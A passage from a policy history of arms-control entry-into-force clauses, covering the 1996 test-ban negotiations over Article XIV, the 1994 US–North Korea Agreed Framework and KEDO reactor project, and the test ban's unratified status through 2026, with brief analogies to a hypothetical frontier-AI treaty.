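3. That conference could bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds majority.
4. A ratifying state that disagreed could defer its own membership until the original condition was met.

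This was effectively a long-stop date, and it protected a state such as Pakistan that did not want to be bound before its rival. India, the United States, Israel and Japan showed interest, but China, Russia, Britain and Pakistan rejected it immediately. The Dutch delegation and some campaigners kept pressing for it, but with eight days left even the governments that favoured a flexible clause did not think it worth pursuing. Johnson thinks a version might have survived if Ramaker had put it in the May draft. This is plausible, since delegations mostly argued over the text already in front of them.

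At a late meeting on 26 June, Weston reportedly told India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, that her country was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and she replied that India was no longer a colony. De Icaza then asked each delegation whether it could accept the May clause. In Johnson's account, many thought he was asking whether they had instructions to oppose it, and only India said no. Two days later Ramaker replaced the list of 37 with the list of 44 and added Canada's idea of a conference after three years. By then London, under American pressure, had told Weston to be more flexible, but too late to change anything.

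### Who insisted, and how firmly

The Acronym Institute blames Britain, Russia and China for the rigid clause. The evidence supports this, though it is stronger on what each government asked for than on what each would have accepted in the end.

Britain's position is the easiest to document because Weston set it out in January 1994 and ministers defended it in Parliament. Its firmness puzzled other delegations, since an Indian test would hardly threaten Britain directly. Weston explained at one point that a strict clause would reassure Pakistan, and that Pakistan's signature would isolate India and make it more likely to join. Pakistan voted for the treaty but then declined to sign it.

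China had formally proposed an even wider list than the final one, covering every member of the Conference and every other state with reactors. But its ambassador, Sha Zukang, never called this point a treaty-breaker, though he did use that term for the rules on on-site inspections. China's statement in the committee's August report lists many complaints about the treaty, but none about Article XIV.

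Berdennikov later maintained that Russia could not have compromised. But a former State Department official recalled a memo in which Moscow proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states conclude the treaty among themselves if the Conference missed its deadline. If the official remembered correctly, Russia could have accepted a treaty without the three threshold states. This is one person's recollection, and few if any of the negotiators in Geneva knew of such a memo.

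The United States wanted a more flexible entry-into-force clause but gave it low priority. Its delegation concentrated on inspections and tried to trade concessions on the clause for concessions on inspections. In July Washington decided that reopening the text was riskier than accepting it, and an American speaker told the Conference on Disarmament that President Clinton would support the chairman's text "without change". The United States then agreed to one change that China wanted, requiring 30 votes in the 51-member council to approve an inspection, and India noticed that the text could be reopened for China.

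Some diplomats suspected a more cynical explanation, that Britain, Russia and China expected India to refuse and wanted an excuse to resume testing in eight or ten years. The Acronym Institute reported this in 1997 but conceded that it might sound like a far-fetched conspiracy theory, and cited no document for it. The simpler explanation, that each government wanted to bind particular rivals and misjudged India, fits the record at least as well.

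### India's refusal

India had called for an end to nuclear testing as early as 1954. By 1996 it had two objections to the substance of the treaty. The text banned only explosions, so advanced states could keep improving their weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. It also contained no commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons within a fixed period. That January, India had proposed that the treaty enter into force only after all its parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. Most delegations thought India was preparing to refuse the treaty, because the nuclear-weapon states would never accept this condition.

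On 20 June Ghose told the Conference that India would not subscribe to the treaty in its existing form. She also rejected any language that affected India's sovereign right to decide whether to join. When the list of 44 appeared eight days later with India on it, she objected that Article XIV created obligations for a country without its consent. Ramaker replied that the article created no obligations for a state outside the treaty, even one whose ratification was required for entry into force.

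Ramaker was right about the law, since a state on the list may refuse indefinitely without breaching anything, but that is also the difficulty. Ghose had a political point, because the clause made India answerable for the failure of a treaty it had already declined and provided for a yearly conference to discuss how to respond. George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia's nuclear politics, had warned in early June that this would inflame Indian opinion, and he thought it self-defeating to require a signature that was unlikely to come. Ghose later told the Conference that parties across India's political spectrum shared the resentment, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996).

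It is less clear whether a different entry-into-force clause would have prevented India's veto in Geneva. According to the Acronym Institute's *1996*, Ghose indicated in June that India would not join the treaty but would block consensus only if the clause required its ratification. On 8 August she proposed entry into force after any 65 ratifications, apparently dropping the link to disarmament. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, thought India's demands were meant to avoid any test ban. He had some grounds, since an Indian government that lasted twelve days in May had reportedly authorised nuclear tests. Iran also opposed the text, for reasons that had little to do with Article XIV, so consensus might have failed anyway.

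India blocked the treaty in committee in mid-August. With Iran's support, it then refused to let the Conference send the General Assembly even a report that left out the text. On 22 August, Belgium's ambassador asked the Conference, in the middle of a speech of thanks, to issue the draft as an official document, and the president agreed before anyone could object. Australia took that document to New York the same day.

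The General Assembly does not need consensus, so the treaty's supporters took the text there to get around India's veto in Geneva. Australia's resolution had 127 co-sponsors, more than two thirds of the membership, which ended any hope of amending the text. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against and 5 abstentions. Ghose declared that India would never sign, and that the treaty would never enter into force while it contained Article XIV. That article gave India and 43 other states each a veto over entry into force.

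### The arithmetic of unanimity

Requiring 44 named states to ratify is a demanding condition even if none has declared that it will refuse. If each state ratifies with probability p, independently of the rest, the probability that all of them ratify is p⁴⁴. This is 0.41 if p is 0.98, and 0.10 if p is 0.95. For the treaty to have an even chance of entering into force, each state would have to be about 98.4 per cent likely to ratify.

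Small changes to the rule would have made entry into force much more likely. If each state's probability of ratifying, p, is 0.95, the treaty's probability of entering into force is 0.66 when only the eight nuclear-capable states are named. It is 0.62 when all 44 are named but any two can be missing. The same multiplication would apply to a clause that ended limits on frontier AI only when 44 named governments agreed.

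The calculation is only an illustration, partly because one of the probabilities was known to be close to zero. Ghose had announced India's refusal before Ramaker drew up the list, so the product was also close to zero, however willing the other 43 states were.

States' decisions also depend on one another. Pakistan would not sign until its "regional situation" warranted it, which diplomats took to mean until India signed. The Acronym Institute expected China to wait for the United States and Russia, and feared that American senators might hold out for India, Pakistan and North Korea. If each state has a 0.95 chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 ratify is about 0.10 when they decide independently. It is higher if they tend to move together, and reaches 0.95 if they all follow a single decision. But refusals then also come in groups, and trying to persuade one holdout achieves little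 while it is waiting for another.

In theory, a strict clause should break this kind of deadlock. Pakistan could have ratified first, knowing that the ban would not bind it until India ratified too, and a few delegates hoped it would. But Pakistan would then have taken on the interim duty in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention while India remained free to test, and it would have given up a bargaining chip. Each new ratification also makes the remaining ones more valuable, so a government that hopes to get something in return for its consent has a reason to go last.

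## 1994–2006: The reactors promised to North Korea

One way around the problem of who goes last is to divide a bargain into steps, so that neither side has to deliver everything before it receives anything. The United States and North Korea tried this in the Agreed Framework, signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea had announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after a dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) over how much plutonium it had already made. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, but by spring 1994 the crisis looked as if it might end in war.

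Most of North Korea's nuclear facilities were at Yongbyon, 60 miles north of Pyongyang. The one working reactor there could make about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the GAO, the American Congress's audit office. North Korea was also building two larger reactors, one at Yongbyon and one at Taechon, which would have added about 200 kilograms a year, enough for about 50 bombs. All three designs used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and were well suited to making plutonium for weapons. The Americans wanted to replace them with light-water reactors, whose spent fuel is harder to turn into bombs.

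### What each side promised

North Korea agreed to shut down the working reactor and the reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, and to stop building the other two reactors. It also agreed to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to let inspectors monitor the freeze, and to eventually dismantle the frozen facilities.

In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003. According to NTI, North Korea would also receive 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995 and then 500,000 tons a year. The oil was supposed to replace the electricity North Korea gave up by freezing its reactors, although GAO noted reports that those reactors were not connected to a power grid.

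The two governments also committed to move towards normal relations by lowering barriers to investment, opening liaison offices and eventually exchanging ambassadors. The United States was to give formal assurances that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea or threaten to do so.

GAO concluded that the Agreed Framework was a nonbinding political agreement. State Department officials told GAO that they had wanted flexibility to respond to North Korea's conduct. They noted that the preamble says the two governments "decided" to act, whereas treaties normally say the parties "agree". GAO did not find the wording entirely clear, but it gave weight to the lack of clauses on amendments and disputes, and to a joint statement of June 1995 in which both sides spoke of "political commitments".

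Two binding agreements then put the Framework into effect. In March 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium to build the reactors and supply the oil. In December KEDO and North Korea signed a supply agreement, which obliged KEDO to provide the reactors and North Korea to repay their cost, without interest, over 20 years after completion. The legal duty to provide the reactors therefore fell on KEDO, not the United States. This structure let the Clinton administration avoid a congressional vote on the Framework. The administration still needed Congress to pay for much of the oil, and GAO observed that nonbinding agreements can pressure Congress to fund commitments it had little part in making.

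### The order of the steps

The main steps were to follow one another in this order:

1. North Korea freezes its reactors and reprocessing plant, and the United States begins to arrange oil deliveries.
2. KEDO and North Korea settle the supply agreement, and KEDO starts to build.
3. When a "significant portion" of the project is complete, North Korea comes into full compliance with its safeguards agreement.
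4. KEDO delivers the "key nuclear components" of the first reactor, and North Korea's stored spent fuel begins to leave the country.
5. KEDO completes the first reactor, and the oil deliveries end.
6. North Korea dismantles its old facilities before KEDO completes the second reactor.

The third step was the central one. Full compliance required North Korea to do everything the IAEA considered necessary to establish how much plutonium it had diverted, including opening all its nuclear facilities. The IAEA, whose questions had set off the crisis in 1993, would therefore judge whether North Korea had complied. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, the CIA estimated that North Korea had failed to account for one or two bombs' worth of plutonium. Full compliance would have settled whether North Korea already had the material for a bomb,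 and its government had good reasons to leave that uncertain.

A "significant portion" referred to construction progress, which KEDO and North Korea could both observe. The supply agreement defined it with a list of building milestones, and unpublished minutes to the Framework reportedly set it at the completion of the first reactor's major non-nuclear components. "Key nuclear components" meant the specialised equipment of the reactor itself, as opposed to turbines or buildings. KEDO controlled the delivery of these components and could withhold them if the inspectors were not satisfied.

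The inspectors needed about three to four years to establish whether North Korea was in full compliance. The Framework fixed the point by which North Korea had to comply fully, but set no date for inspections to start. The United States wanted North Korea to begin cooperating as soon as possible, but North Korea could answer that the Framework didn't require this until a significant portion of the project was complete.

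If KEDO had been ready to ship the nuclear components in 2006, two years before the first reactor was likely to run at the earliest, inspectors who needed three to four years would have had to start in 2002 or 2003. The site then had little more than foundations, so North Korea would have had to give up its secret before it had received much in return. If the inspectors had started only when the buildings were ready for the components, the builders would have had to wait for years, and North Korea could have blamed the Americans for the delay. A clause that lifted limits on frontier AI after an inspection would have the same problem unless it also set a date for the inspectors to start.

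North Korea hindered the inspectors' preparations. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) found that the IAEA was confident work had stopped at the five frozen facilities, but North Korea would not allow safeguards on the liquid waste from reprocessing, which can help show how much plutonium a plant has separated. North Korea also refused to tell inspectors where it kept components intended for the unfinished reactors, according to a New York Times story summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 15 July, 1998* (1998). In June of that year, the IAEA (1998) still could not verify North Korea's original declaration of its nuclear material.

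### Behind schedule from the first year

KEDO's records, chiefly its *Light Water Reactor Project* and *Annual Report 2002* (2002), allow a fairly exact comparison of the project's progress with the 2003 target.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 1994 | The United States and North Korea sign the Agreed Framework |
| December 1995 | KEDO and North Korea sign the supply agreement |
| August 1997 | KEDO signs a preliminary works contract with the Korea Electric Power Corporation, eventually worth more than $93 million |
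| December 1999 | They sign the main contract, with a base value of $4.182 billion, which takes effect in February 2000 |
| September 2001 | North Korea issues the construction permit, and digging begins for the foundations |
| August 2002 | KEDO pours the first concrete for the reactor buildings |
| February 2003 | KEDO postpones work on the second reactor |
| December 2003 | KEDO suspends the whole project |
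| January 2006 | The last workers leave the site |
| May 2006 | KEDO terminates the project |

The main contract took effect more than five years after the Framework, and workers poured the first concrete only about a year before both reactors were due. Even without the crisis of late 2002, the first reactor was unlikely to run before 2008.

The first problem was the supply agreement. The Framework called for "best efforts" to conclude it within six months. Aoki (2017), in *KEDO*, says it was nine months late, though the documents' dates show a delay closer to eight. North Korea at first refused to take South Korean reactors. It later agreed, but insisted on calling them American because the technology came from the United States, while South Korea wanted to call them Korean. In June 1995 the negotiators agreed on a technical description that mentioned the design's American origin but not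 South Korea. According to USIA (1995), the American government's information agency, Thomas Hubbard, speaking for the American side, said that North Korea understood it would get a South Korean model from a South Korean contractor and would maintain the freeze.

KEDO had to negotiate eight further protocols with North Korea, whose government none of KEDO's founders recognised. They covered matters from transport and communications to what would happen if North Korea failed to pay. KEDO lists the first three as concluded in 1996 and the last in 2001. The main contract could take effect only after South Korea's government had approved it and KEDO had arranged loans in Seoul and Tokyo. KEDO had modelled the reactors on a South Korean plant, but the manufacturer that had supplied that plant's turbines then declined to take part, and KEDO had to find another.

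North Korea caused some of the later delay. In April 2000 it withdrew about half of its 185 workers in a dispute over their contract. KEDO approved hiring replacements from Uzbekistan, and about 430 arrived in 2001. Aoki reports that this cost more than the pay rise North Korea was demanding, but some KEDO members thought it important not to give in. KEDO expected to need as many as 4,000 North Korean workers at the peak of construction, so the dispute would have got worse.

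Money was a problem throughout. South Korea offered to pay 70 per cent of an estimated $4.6 billion for the reactors, and Japan about $1 billion, but nobody had agreed to pay the rest. The oil was harder to finance, although it cost far less. Republicans, who were mostly hostile to the Framework, won both houses of Congress within three weeks of the signing. In January 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress that the project would cost the United States $20 to $30 million a year, which Aoki calls a vast underestimate. The European Union joined KEDO's board in 1997 and contributed $15 million a year, but oil deliveries were still often late.

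Contributions for oil totaled $12 million in 1995 and $88 million in 2002, according to the yearly figures in Wikipedia's *KEDO funding*, which were compiled from KEDO's 2005 annual report. Funding for the reactors came to only $54 million in the five years to 1999, then jumped to $413 million in 2000. These numbers are second-hand, but they total $735 million for 2000 and 2001, close to the $745 million in loans that KEDO had spent by the end of 2001, according to its annual report.

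The project was 35 per cent complete and had cost $1.5 billion, according to the final figures that KEDO's chairman gave at a conference in Washington (Chang 2006, *The Unfinished Project*). The site itself probably looked less complete than that. The builders had levelled a 60-metre hill and put in a harbour, roads, housing and a training centre. But at the first reactor they had only placed eight rings of the containment building's steel lining and poured the outer concrete as far as the third, and they had barely begun the second reactor. The percentage presumably includes the infrastructure, the engineering and the manufactured components, which KEDO had put into storage.

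### October 2002

George W. Bush became president in January 2001 and ordered a review of policy towards North Korea. In March he told South Korea's president, Kim Dae Jung, that he was sceptical of talks with the North. In January 2002 he included North Korea in an "axis of evil", and North Korea accused Washington of a hostile policy meant to stifle it. The Arms Control Association writes that the review at first favoured further negotiations. Before the administration could publish the review, American intelligence found that North Korea was seeking centrifuge technology to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb that requires neither reactors nor plutonium.

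American officials confronted the North Koreans at a meeting on 4 October 2002, and the United States announced afterwards that North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme. North Korea denied making the admission. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea later admitted to the programme when American officials presented new evidence.

The American complaint about enrichment had a sound basis in the agreement's text, although enrichment did not breach the freeze clause, which covered only the graphite reactors and related facilities. North Korea had also promised to take steps to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both had renounced enrichment plants. And it had promised to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from seeking nuclear weapons by any route.

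Both sides then undid the exchange within a few weeks. In November KEDO's board decided to stop the oil shipments starting in December. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen facilities, and it expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, effective the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993.

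KEDO kept building for most of 2003, though in what Chang calls an "invisible slowdown". It suspended work for a year from 1 December because, its board said, North Korea had not met "the conditions necessary for continuing" (KEDO, 2003). The Bush administration had wanted to end the project permanently, while South Korea tried to keep it alive, according to PBS's *International Consortium Suspends North Korea Nuclear Power Project* (2003). Washington took almost two years to overcome its partners' resistance, according to the Southeast Missourian's *U.S., partners agree to end North Korean light water reactor project*. When the board terminated the project on 31 May 2006, KEDO cited North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to perform the steps required in the supply agreement.

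KEDO relied on the binding supply agreement rather than the political Framework. It did not need to invoke the condition about full safeguards compliance, which had almost certainly not come due because a significant portion of the project was never completed. North Korea accused the United States and KEDO of ending the project unilaterally and claimed the equipment left at the site as compensation. North Korea could blame KEDO's slow construction for the unmet condition, and KEDO could blame North Korea's restart at Yongbyon.

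### What eight years of the freeze were worth

Inspectors monitored the freeze from November 1994 until they left in December 2002. During those eight years, North Korea produced no plutonium at the frozen facilities. In April 2000, American-funded technicians finished sealing the working reactor's spent fuel in containers.

Estimates of how many bombs this prevented vary widely. Hubbard, who had helped to negotiate the arrangements and was by then the American ambassador to South Korea, said in 2003 that North Korea could otherwise have had as many as 100 weapons. His figure assumes that North Korea would have finished its two large reactors and run them well. A more cautious estimate includes only the small reactor, which could have made 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, or about 56 kilograms in eight years. That is enough for up to 14 bombs at the 4 kilograms that the Department of Energy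 considered the minimum for one. The truth probably lies between these figures, since North Korea had expected to finish the larger reactors in the mid-1990s.

The freeze was easy to reverse, however, because the sealed fuel was still at Yongbyon. It was to leave only when the nuclear components arrived. North Korea later claimed to have reprocessed all 8,000 rods. American officials thought in 2004 that it had probably reprocessed most or all of them and might have made six to eight bombs, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The power station, by contrast, was only a third built and of no use to anyone. North Korea had burned several years' worth of oil and kept the means to restart, while the Americans and their allies had gained eight years without new plutonium. In material terms, South Korea probably lost the most, since it paid most of the bill for the reactors.

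### Cheating, delay or design

Those who blame North Korea can point to the enrichment programme and to the waste tanks and missing components of 1998, which show that it was uncooperative well before Bush took office. But the IAEA had confirmed the freeze itself, the part of the bargain that the Americans had cared about most in 1994. Evidence that the enrichment programme existed does not show whether North Korea wanted it as a way to cheat from the start or as insurance in case the reactors never came.

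The case against the United States rests on late oil deliveries, slow reactor construction and slow progress towards normal relations. The United States did not substantially ease its trade sanctions until June 2000, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright visited Pyongyang that October, three months before Clinton's term ended. Some of Bush's officials wanted the Framework to fail. John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, later described the intelligence on enrichment as "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". This is strong evidence of his motives, but weaker evidence of what caused the delays, because most of them came before 2001 and North Korea caused some of them.

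Critics of the deal's design argue that it left the hardest steps until last. Wit (1999) had already named the coming safeguards requirement as a challenge for KEDO, along with domestic politics and shortages of money. Nobody had taken responsibility for other difficult problems. North Korea's grid could not have carried the output of even one of the new reactors, and Aoki puts the cost of upgrading it at more than $1 billion, which none of KEDO's members wanted to pay. Nobody had settled who would pay for the damage after a nuclear accident. North Korea would also have needed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States before it could receive important components, because the reactor design relied on American technology.

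A good defence of putting the hard steps last is that the two sides could agree on nothing else in 1994. If the Americans had demanded a full account of past plutonium at the start, they would probably not have got the freeze. Delay can also make a hard step easier. 38 North's *KEDO* (2021) argues that a reactor close to completion would have been effective leverage, because North Korea's leader could have seen it from the railway and would have had to choose between electricity and his weapons programme.

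This argument works if a government values what it must give up first at less than p × V, where V is the value of the reward and p is the probability that the other side delivers it. If North Korea valued the reactors at 100 and its nuclear secrets at 60, it would disclose the secrets only if it thought KEDO was more than 60 per cent likely to finish the reactors. Each year of visible building should raise p, and each late shipment or hostile speech should lower it. In October 2002, the first concrete had been poured only two months before, and the American president had named North Korea as part of an axis of evil, so p was presumably low.

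On this view, the three explanations complement each other. The enrichment programme determined when the exchange broke down and gave opponents in Washington a serious reason to end it. The delays meant that neither side had much to lose by then, since North Korea was receiving only oil and the reactors were still years away. The order of the steps mattered mostly because it made the agreement depend on a long construction period in which governments could change. If KEDO had built on schedule, the safeguards condition would have come due while the Clinton administration, which had negotiated it, was probably still in office. North Korea might well have refused to comply even then, but KEDO would have found out before spending most of its money.

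The decision to stop the oil is harder to defend. The oil was the only material benefit North Korea regularly received in return for the freeze. Cutting it off gave North Korea a reason to restart plutonium production but did not end the enrichment programme. The Bush administration could reasonably reply that continuing the shipments would have rewarded cheating, but the Framework offered no smaller penalty, such as putting the oil money in escrow while the two sides argued about the evidence.

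### Who goes first

After 2002 the bargaining moved to talks among the United States, China, Japan, Russia and the two Koreas. In July 2005 South Korea offered to give up the KEDO project and to send the North two million kilowatts of electricity by cable, the same capacity as the two reactors, if the North dismantled its nuclear programme. North Korea returned to the talks but kept asking for reactors. Chang took this as a sign that it badly needed energy, though a country that needed only energy might have accepted the cable. North Korea may have disliked a supply that Seoul could switch off, or it may have wanted the reactors for other reasons.

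On 19 September 2005 the six governments agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". The next day North Korea declared it would need the reactors before it dismantled anything. The American negotiator, Christopher Hill, said the appropriate time would come after North Korea had completely dismantled its weapons and programmes and was complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards.

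The 1994 Framework had at least avoided this, because both sides could start with small, reversible steps. By 2005 they trusted each other less, and they would have entered a second attempt remembering how the first had failed. Quinones (2006), in *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*, blames the consortium's end on growing mistrust between North Korea on one side and the United States and Japan on the other.

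In 2004, Jean-Pierre Leng, the European Union's representative on KEDO's board, had proposed that KEDO finish the reactors and then run them itself for 30 or 50 years under IAEA supervision, in a special economic zone around the site. North Korea would get electricity without controlling the fuel, so the Americans would have less reason to insist on complete dismantlement first. Chang thought nobody could seriously consider the idea unless North Korea fundamentally changed its attitude to nuclear weapons.

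## 1996–2026: The test ban without entry into force

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, five months after KEDO terminated the reactor project, and had tested five more by September 2017. None of the six tests breached the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because North Korea has never signed it and it is not in force.

At first the treaty seemed likely to do better. It needs ratification by all 44 Annex 2 states to enter into force, and 26 had ratified by the end of 1999. The dates are in the *Report of the Conference* (2025) from the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, which for now is only a preparatory commission. Russia followed in June 2000, and Indonesia brought the number to 36 in February 2012. No Annex 2 state has ratified since, and Russia's withdrawal in November 2023 reduced the count to 35. Other countries have kept joining, but their ratifications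 do not bring entry into force any nearer. Tonga's, in July 2026, was the 179th, and in November the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant that another state was close.

### The nine holdouts

Seven of the nine holdouts have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having them. Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states that have ratified.

President Clinton signed the treaty for the United States on the day it opened for signature. Ratification needed two thirds of the Senate, but on 13 October 1999 only 48 senators voted in favour, with 51 against. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, opponents argued mainly that the ban would hamper the modernisation of American weapons and that adversaries would find ways to cheat undetected.

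The first argument has weakened. *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (Kimball, 2025) notes that the directors of the American weapons laboratories have found that the arsenal does not need explosive tests to stay reliable. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, but Brandon Williams, who runs the government agency that maintains the warheads, also told Congress in 2025 that he "would not advise testing", according to *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (Giacomo, 2025). These assurances concern existing weapons, so they only partly answer a senator who wants new designs. The worry about cheating is harder to dismiss, because the monitoring network still cannot identify very small explosions.

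No president has put the treaty to another vote. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification but lacked the votes, and Joe Biden supported the treaty without pushing for ratification. Just 34 of the 100 US senators can block ratification and so keep the treaty out of force, even though 179 states have ratified it.

Russia said it withdrew its ratification to match the American position, which it can do without testing a weapon. TASS reported that the Russian diplomat Mikhail Kondratenkov called the withdrawal "a natural response to the disparity" and said that Congress had refused to ratify on an invented pretext. Russia is still a signatory and has kept its laws for carrying out the treaty, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira in *Nuclear Testing*.

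| Holdout | Status | Position | Whose decision seems to matter most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Signed; Senate refused consent in 1999 | Not pursuing ratification | Its own Senate |
| Russia | Ratified in 2000, withdrew in 2023 | Wants parity with the United States | United States |
| China | Signed | Says it supports the treaty's purpose | United States |
| India | Not signed | Objected in 1996 to the lack of a disarmament deadline and to its place on the list | The nuclear-weapon states |
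| Pakistan | Not signed | Cited its "regional situation" | India |
| Israel | Signed | Says it supports the treaty's purpose | Its neighbours, including Iran |
| Egypt | Signed | Says it supports the treaty's purpose | Israel |
| Iran | Signed | Opposed the final text in 1996 | Israel and the United States |
| North Korea | Not signed | Announced a moratorium in 2018 | United States |

The last column is partly guesswork. Russia has said which country it is matching, and diplomats understood Pakistan to be waiting for India, but the entries for the Middle East and North Korea are inferences from older disputes.

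If the guesses are roughly right, more of the holdouts are waiting for the United States than for any other country. American ratification would remove Russia's stated reason for staying out and make China's position awkward. India might then reconsider, and Pakistan might follow, although India's objections were never only about its rivals. The three Middle Eastern states and North Korea could still each block the treaty from entering into force.

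Floyd wants the United States, Russia and China to ratify together, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons testing* recommends that the United States and China ratify in the same period and that Russia ratify again. Ratifying together would solve the problem of who goes last among these three, but it would require all three governments to be willing in the same year and 67 American senators to agree.

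### What operates without entry into force

The signatories set up the preparatory commission on 19 November 1996, less than two months after the treaty opened, to prepare the verification system and promote ratification. Because the treaty requires the system to be working on the day of entry into force, the commission had a reason to start building at once, and it has kept building for nearly thirty years. Negotiators of an AI agreement could likewise fund its inspectors from the day of signature, so that evidence would already be available when the parties considered lifting the limits.

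According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the finished network will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, the organisation had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, about 91 per cent of the total. Most of the stations record waves in the ground, the oceans or the air, which reveal where an explosion happened and how large it was. The others collect radioactive particles and gases, which can show that the explosion was nuclear.

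The designers wanted the network to detect an explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Floyd told Kommersant that it can now detect 500 tonnes, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, anywhere in the world. The stations picked up all six North Korean tests. Their data have also helped rebut false claims that nuclear tests caused earthquakes in Iran, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation (2025).

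The data go to Vienna and from there to all 188 signatories, including the holdouts among them. Two holdouts, Russia and China, have continued to help build the system that would monitor them. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities, and the CTBTO certified the last of them in December 2023, a month after Russia withdrew its ratification. China had a station certified in 2025.

But much of this depends on goodwill and money. Only 42 of the 89 host countries have an agreement in force on matters such as access and customs duties. Many stations are ageing, and late in 2025 the member states froze the budget for two years in cash terms, so inflation will reduce its value.

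The remaining restraint on testing comes from national moratoria. The five nuclear-weapon states declared theirs in the 1990s, India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2018. A government can end its moratorium with an announcement, as events in late 2025 made clear.

### "On an equal basis"

In September 2025 signatories met in New York for the fourteenth conference on bringing the treaty into force. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel attended, but the other five holdouts are missing from the CTBTO's list of participants. The conference adopted its final declaration at the first of two meetings, before the general debate. Most of the declaration's fifteen measures are to encourage or support something, and one is a request that the holdouts volunteer information about their progress. The CTBTO's *14th Article XIV Conference calls for renewed action* (2025) records that China, Egypt and Israel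 spoke in favour of the treaty's object and purpose. None offered a date for ratifying it.

Five weeks later, on 30 October, President Trump announced that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say whether he meant nuclear explosions or flight tests of missiles. On 2 November Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the plans as "system tests" with "non-critical explosions", which would test a weapon's other parts without a nuclear explosion.

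On 10 November, however, an American representative told a CTBTO meeting that testing activities on an equal basis would begin immediately, infonews.ca reported. He tied the decision to American suspicions that Russia and China had conducted "supercritical" tests. These produce a self-sustaining chain reaction, even if only a tiny one, and the five nuclear-weapon states agree that the treaty bans them. Subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining reaction, are allowed. If the United States meant to match what it thinks its rivals are doing, "equal" could mean explosions too small for the network to identify.

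Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first.

The day after Trump's announcement, a General Assembly committee voted on the annual resolution supporting the treaty. InDepthNews reported 172 votes in favour and one against, from the United States. The United States explained that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification" and therefore could not support calls for it.

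A year later nobody had carried out the threat. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*, a speech from September 2026, Kimball said the administration had taken no active steps that year towards explosive testing. He believed the White House was still exploring its options, and he said progress on the missing ratifications had stopped.

### An accusation that nobody can check

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno (2026), an American under-secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He also said that China was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira report that the United States later placed the event at Lop Nor, China's test site, and cited a magnitude of 2.75 recorded by a seismic station in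 Kazakhstan. It argued that the signal fitted a single explosion and matched neither mining nor an earthquake, and that China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber.

The CTBTO had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. Floyd said they fell far below the 500 tonnes at which the network can confidently judge a cause. In an interview published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's statement as proof that the network had found nothing resembling a nuclear test. That overstates what Floyd said, because the network can neither identify nor rule out so small an explosion. The American evidence is also thin for so serious a charge, and in October 2026 the Arms Control Association still called the public data inconclusive.

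If the treaty were in force, the next steps would be consultation and then an on-site inspection. A party would request the inspection, and the organisation's Executive Council would have to approve it. The CTBTO cannot send inspectors until the treaty enters into force, so it holds practice inspections, most recently in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the organisers shipped in about 150 tonnes of equipment. Some 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. One team played the inspectors and another played the country under inspection. The organisers had planted clues in the desert for the inspectors to find, but used no nuclear material. In Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), a CTBTO official says this was only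 the third such exercise in thirty years, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

An inspection might not have settled the Lop Nor case. The United States made its detailed charge more than five years after the event, and some traces, such as radioactive gases, fade within weeks or months. China would also have lobbied the council hard against approving an inspection. Still, China would have had to accept inspectors or openly refuse them. Now it can deny the charge without consequence, and the United States can use the charge to justify its own tests without having to prove it.

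### Ways round Article XIV

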